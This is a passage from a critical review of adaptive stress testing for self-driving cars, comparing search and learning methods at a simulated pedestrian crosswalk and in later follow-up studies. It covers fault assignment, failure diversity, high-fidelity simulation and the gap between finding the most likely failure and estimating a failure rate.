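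On this estimate, the tree search found collisions but did little to make them more probable. Its sensor errors were small in metres but typical for the model. Its accelerations were also typical in size, and they happened to point in directions that led to a collision. In scenario 2, the same rates would give a score of −38 after about 32 steps. This is close to the 31 steps that a car that never brakes would take to cover the 35 m to the crosswalk, using the *Tutorial*'s values.

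Two features of the search could explain this. First, to remove the noise from a single step, the search has to find a seed that makes all four sensor errors tiny. The chance that all four fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about 1 in 25,000, and the search tries perhaps a few hundred seeds at its most visited node. Second, the search ranks seeds by their average reward. A run without a collision lowers the reward by at least 10,000, while a noisy step lowers it by about 1. As long as some of the runs through a seed end without a collision, the average mostly reflects how often that happens, and the noise hardly affects it.

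The learning solver has the same penalty for a miss. But once nearly all its runs end in a collision, the remaining differences in reward come from the disturbances, and the solver can make those disturbances smaller over many batches. Its 800,000 steps make up 200 batches.

In his doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, Koren (2021) repeats the general claim that deep reinforcement learning is better than tree search on problems with continuous states. But a 2019 rerun of the crossing gave a more mixed result. Koren and Kochenderfer ran both solvers from 32 starting conditions, with a limit of 50 steps and a penalty of $M$ per step. The feed-forward learning solver found collisions from 29 of them and the tree search from 21. The learning solver's best collision scored −139, against −146 for the tree search, but the tree search had the better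 average, −193 against −230. Each average covers only the collisions that the solver found, so the learning solver's may be lower partly because it succeeded from harder starting points.

### The missing comparison with random testing

Koren and colleagues motivate their method by the inefficiency of direct sampling, but they do not report how direct sampling performs on the crossing. With a driving program this simple, it might have done reasonably well. The tree search in scenario 2 needed an average of 18,500 steps for its first collision, which is at least 185 runs. That is few enough that random sampling could plausibly have matched it. (It is also surprisingly many if steady walking is enough to cause a collision. Perhaps random sensor errors often placed the pedestrian in the road early, and the car braked sooner.)

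Later experiments show that AST's advantage over random sampling depends heavily on the system under test. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The disturbances were errors in the perceived position of that vehicle. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. But the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs under random testing. Koren and colleagues tested a modified version of that model at the crosswalk. Their scenario and noise were different, so the percentage does not apply to their study, but a method that beats random sampling on a robust planner may add little on a weak one.

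Warner and colleagues' results also show that a method can find collisions efficiently without finding the most probable ones. AST found collisions much more efficiently than a second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous noise and caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of runs. But the second method's collisions had a much higher average log-probability, −1,491 against −2,870 for AST's, even though AST's reward used the log-probability directly. The learning solver's better scores at the crosswalk therefore show that it beat the tree search, but outside scenario 2 they give little idea of how close it came to the most probable collision.

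*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier comparison in which a learning-based test generator had beaten random testing. After correcting how the original study measured collisions, the replication found no advantage for learning. A redesigned agent, with a simpler reward and an algorithm that handles continuous states, did beat random testing. The replicated method was not AST, but these results show that a learning solver's advantage over random testing has to be measured in each case.

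### Who was to blame for the collisions

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3, and say these collisions don't show the car's designer what to improve. They blame the car in scenario 2 because it ignores pedestrians until they are in the road, and they propose making the driving program account for pedestrians beyond the kerb. They assigned blame by examining the paths, without a formal test of responsibility.

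The only collision that called for a change to the car was therefore also the easiest to find, and it came from a fault that Koren and his colleagues had already described when they introduced the driving program. The collisions found in the two scenarios that needed a search were of no use to a designer.

Koren and colleagues trace this to the failure set $E$, which includes any collision with a pedestrian. The solver gets the same reward whether the car drives into a pedestrian or the pedestrian walks into the car, so it picks whichever collision requires smaller disturbances. If the car brakes for people in the road, that will often be the pedestrian walking into the car. They recommend restricting $E$ to collisions for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal definition of responsibility in traffic, which they leave to future work.

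Corso and colleagues later recreated the crossing with one pedestrian and confirmed the bias in a larger sample. They trained a solver, counting any collision as a failure, and drew 1,000 action sequences from it. They then checked the car's behaviour in each collision against a published set of driving rules. In most collisions the car was not at fault. In one typical case it slowed down as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side.

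## How later studies reused the crossing and changed the method

### Searching for the car's own mistakes

After Corso and colleagues confirmed that pedestrians caused most of the collisions, they changed the search so that those collisions no longer counted. They assigned fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published in 2017. RSS defines a minimum safe gap along the road and another across it. When the actual gaps are both below these minimums, each party must respond in a set way, and a party that doesn't is responsible for the collision.

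Corso and colleagues assumed that the car reacts instantly. For a pedestrian who is not moving along the road, the safe gap in that direction is then the car's stopping distance,

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the required braking rate, 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 11.17 m/s this comes to 9.1 m (a reader's calculation from their settings). The car's duty depends on which gap became too short last. If the pedestrian is already in front of the car when it comes within 9.1 m, the car has to brake at the required rate or harder. If the car is already that close when the pedestrian comes in from the side, it only has to avoid moving sideways towards the pedestrian, which a car that keeps to its lane does anyway. The rules therefore clear a car when a pedestrian walks into its side.

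The new failure set contained only collisions in which the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. Corso and colleagues retrained the solver and again drew 1,000 action sequences. The car now shared some blame in every collision, and in most it behaved improperly for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, a failure that a designer can work on. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose the settings carefully because these affect which failures the search finds.

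(They also replaced the distance hint with a term based on the fraction of improper steps, meant to draw the search towards bad driving. As printed, with a positive coefficient, the term penalises a run more when the car behaves worse. This is probably a misprint, but anyone repeating the work should check the sign.)

O'Kelly and colleagues had argued in 2018 against building blame into a test. They gave the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Whether the car acted correctly depends on whom it endangered and what exceptions the rules allow. They preferred to estimate how probable an accident is without assigning fault. But a probability alone would not have excluded the cases where pedestrians walk into stationary cars, and a designer looking for something to fix still has to separate those out.

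The search also tended to return the same failure repeatedly. To test a remedy, Corso and colleagues set up a larger version of the crossing, with two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the road. Coming within half a metre counted as a failure. They had the tree search find 25 failures, and in all of them the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

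They then added a reward for variety. To calculate it, they split each failing path into a fixed number of segments, averaged the position in each segment, and measured how far these averages were from those of the best failures found so far. Paths farther from those failures earned a larger reward.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the variety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
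| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The number of iterations was the same in both cases, so the ten new failures did not come from a longer search. They can be less probable, though, because the bonus can give an unusual path a higher score than a more probable one. The user has to decide how large a drop in probability to accept. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

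### One network for many starting positions

The 2018 network could test the car from only one starting position, and it required the simulator's internal state as input. In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer addressed both problems with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Its inputs are the previous environment action and the starting conditions. These inputs and the network's memory of earlier actions replace the simulator's state, much as the list of seeds did in the aircraft work.

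Koren and Kochenderfer varied five starting conditions: the pedestrian's position along and across the road, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance and speed. The car, for example, started between 26.25 m and 43.75 m from the crosswalk. Splitting each range in half gives 32 regions and splitting it in three gives 243, so training a separate network for each region soon becomes impractical. They instead trained a single network on starting conditions drawn at random from the whole space. For comparison, they ran the older solvers and a recurrent network that did not take the starting conditions as input, separately at the centre of each of the 32 regions.

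| Solver | Collisions found | Average reward of collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 of 32 points | −193 | −146 |
| 2018 network | 29 of 32 points | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained separately at each point | 30 of 32 points | −236 | −126 |
| Recurrent network, trained on all starts, tested at the points | 25 of 32 points | −148 | −99 |
| Same network, tested across the regions | 32 of 32 regions | −134 | −92 |

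The perfect score in the last row comes from an easier test. Koren and Kochenderfer sampled several starts in each region and kept the best result, whereas the other solvers had to succeed from the exact centre. At the centres, the general network found fewer collisions than the 2018 network. Its collisions were much more probable on average, but each average excludes starts where the solver found no collision.

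With the plain Mahalanobis distance as the penalty, 50 steps of ordinary random disturbances under the 2018 model would score about −117, by a reader's estimate. The average collision from each of the older solvers was therefore less probable than such a run, and only the general network's best collisions scored higher.

The general network converged after about 100 training iterations, while the separately trained ones were still improving after 500. The number of simulator steps is unclear because the paper gives the batch size both as 500,000 steps and as 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which would total at most 50,000.

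### Doing without the distance hint

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested the search without a measure of how close a run came to failure, since a tester may not always have a useful one. Without that measure, the remaining reward can steer the search away from failures, because it favours ordinary behaviour at each step and a good driving program fails only when something unusual happens.

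Go-Explore is an algorithm that set records on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete several tasks before earning any reward. It stores the situations it has reached. In each iteration it picks one, favoring those that look promising or that it has seldom tried, replays the actions that led there, and explores from there at random. Koren and Kochenderfer identified each situation by its time step and a rounded version of the latest action, so the algorithm did not need access to the simulator's state.

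They used three versions of the crossing:

| Version | Pedestrian's starting $y$ | Time steps | Distance hint | Solvers that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | On | All three |
| Medium | −6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | Off | Tree search, Go-Explore |
| Hard | −6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | Off | Go-Explore |

The medium and hard versions both last five seconds and differ only in the number of choices the solver has to make, which is twice as high in the hard one. That difference was enough to make the tree search fail. On the medium version, the tree search found collisions that were more probable than those Go-Explore found.

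The learning solver failed, but it might have succeeded with a longer run. Each solver had 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulator steps, as it did in 2018, each solver had 50,000 steps in total, a sixteenth of what the 2018 network used with one pedestrian and the hint switched on.

Koren and Kochenderfer also used the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018, to improve every collision they found. The algorithm trains a network from a known successful path. Training begins near the end of the path, where only a few more good actions are needed, and the starting point moves back in stages until the network can complete the whole run. On the easy version, where the best possible score is zero as in the second 2018 scenario, the learning solver alone did not get close to zero. With the backward algorithm added, both the learning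 solver and the tree search did. However, this stage used batches ten times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

All of these studies used a simulator that runs quickly because it leaves out most of what a real car does. Carmakers also use detailed simulators with realistic sensors and vehicle physics, in which hundreds of thousands of steps can take too much computation. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, proposed finding a collision in a fast simulator first and then adapting it to the detailed one with the backward algorithm. The last of their five trials used DriveSim, a simulator made by the chipmaker NVIDIA, where Ahmed Nassar worked.

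The network tries variations on the collision from the low-fidelity simulator, so that collision doesn't have to work unchanged. It starts ten steps from the end and moves back four steps whenever it finds a collision. If it moves back five times in a row without finding one, the method rejects the original collision as a product of the low-fidelity simulator's inaccuracy. The table gives the number of steps to the first collision.

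| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, new method | Detailed steps, reusing the cheap run's network | Detailed steps, direct learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No tracker to smooth the measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
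| Simple sensor errors instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |
| Basic crossing simulator instead of DriveSim | 265,450 | 4,060 | Not reported | Not reported |

The largest measured reduction in detailed steps was in the lidar trial, where the car mapped its surroundings from simulated laser distance readings. The new method needed under 5 per cent as many detailed steps there as direct learning did.

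In the first three trials, the method used more steps in total, fast and detailed combined, than direct learning did, so it saves time only if detailed steps are slow enough compared with fast ones. In the tracker trial, a detailed step would have to take more than about four times as long as a fast one (a reader's calculation, for the version that trains a new network). Detailed simulators can easily be that slow. The DriveSim run took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step, and at that speed the tracker trial's 44,800 steps of direct learning would take more than four and a half days.

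Reusing the network from the run that needed less computation was faster in every case listed in the table, but Koren and colleagues also saw cases in which the reused network found no collision and a newly trained one did. They suggest trying the old network first and training a new one if it fails.

The DriveSim trial showed that AST can be connected to an industrial simulator, but the car still used the modified Intelligent Driver Model from 2018, so the trial did not test an industrial driving program. The method is also more likely to find failures that have a close counterpart in the less detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues accept that it could miss failures that occur only in the detailed simulator, which are a large part of the reason for running one.

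### A likely failure is not a failure rate

They write that this bias could be a critical flaw in a method for estimating the total probability of failure, but AST does not have that goal. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure (the task AST is designed for), and estimating the overall probability of failure.

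The second and third tasks can rank two systems in opposite order. Suppose one driving program has a single failing path with a probability of one in a million, and another has 1,000 failing paths with a probability of one in ten million each. AST would find a failure in the first program that is ten times as probable as any in the second, yet the second program fails 100 times as often. Koren and colleagues note in their general formulation that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their sum, and it holds only if the search has found the most likely one. They acknowledge that a search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones.

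O'Kelly and colleagues set out to estimate the total. They simulated six cars on about 2 km of the I-80 highway in California, with one car under test and the other five driven by models trained on recorded traffic. They wanted the probability that the time to collision would fall below a given threshold. They used importance sampling, with an algorithm called the cross-entropy method that repeatedly adjusts the distribution of starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards dangerous runs. The reweighted estimate is

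$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ is dangerous}\}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original distribution of traffic and $p_\theta$ is the adjusted one. If the adjusted distribution produces a dangerous run ten times as often as real traffic would, that run is given a weight of one tenth.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a driving program that steers by camera, using a threshold of 0.22 seconds. With 50,000 runs from the adjusted distribution, they estimated 5.9 dangerous runs per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8. The same number of ordinary random runs gave 11.3, with a standard error of 4.6. The 50,000 runs don't include the 20,000 used to learn the adjusted distribution, but the method is still more precise when those are counted. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied a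 related method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system.

AST has no such correction, so the share of its runs that end in a collision is a poor measure of how often the car would crash. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a Stanford report for the insurer Allstate, therefore call this share a "biased" probability of failure. They still combine it with six other measures, such as the car's closing speed at impact, into an overall risk score. Such a score may help compare driving programs tested with the same search, but it is not an accident rate.

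Their report also compares tree search with random sampling, which the 2018 paper did not do. They tested the Intelligent Driver Model in six scenarios, with five trials of each method and 1,000 runs per trial.

| Scenario | Random runs that failed | Tree-search runs that failed | First failure, random | First failure, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 18.9% | 69.7% | Run 6 | Run 6 |
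| Crossing an intersection | 0.5% | 34.1% | Run 84 | Run 59 |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.2% | 10.1% | Run 207 | Run 292 |

At the crosswalk, random sampling found its first failure as quickly as the tree search did. The tree search was better at finding many failures, and in the two scenarios where failures were rare, it found much more probable ones. The crosswalk came from a different simulator, so these rates do not apply to the 2018 crossing, but they make it more plausible that random sampling would have found collisions there quickly too.

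### How other work cites the paper

Koren and Kochenderfer credited the 2018 paper with different contributions in their later AST papers. In 2019, they cited it as the work that introduced the deep reinforcement learning solver, and reused its crossing "for bench-marking purposes". In 2020, they cited it for both solvers and for the distance hint. In 2021, writing with Nassar, they cited it for the tree search and cited their 2019 paper for deep reinforcement learning.

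The survey by Corso and colleagues cites the 2018 paper for its use of miss distance and trust region policy optimisation, for its crosswalk test scenario, and as the source of the AST Toolbox. The toolbox is the only academic tool in the survey that looks for the most likely failure. Three of the survey's five authors, Koren, Lee and Kochenderfer, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

The crossing has served as a benchmark mainly within one research group. Kochenderfer co-authored every study described here that reuses it. He also supervised Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), in which Corso tested a rules-based driving policy at a crosswalk. Researchers who build failure-finding tools have held an annual competition on shared problems since 2017. According to the survey, four tools took part in the falsification category in 2019, and the AST Toolbox was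 not among them.

Papers on other methods also cite this line of research. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which estimates failure rates with importance sampling, cites the 2018 paper. *MARL-OT* (2025), which uses several cooperating learning agents to guide the search for safety violations, cites the 2021 paper on detailed simulators. A textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation*, is scheduled for release on 10 November 2026. It is by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, including Corso and Moss, who also worked on the survey.
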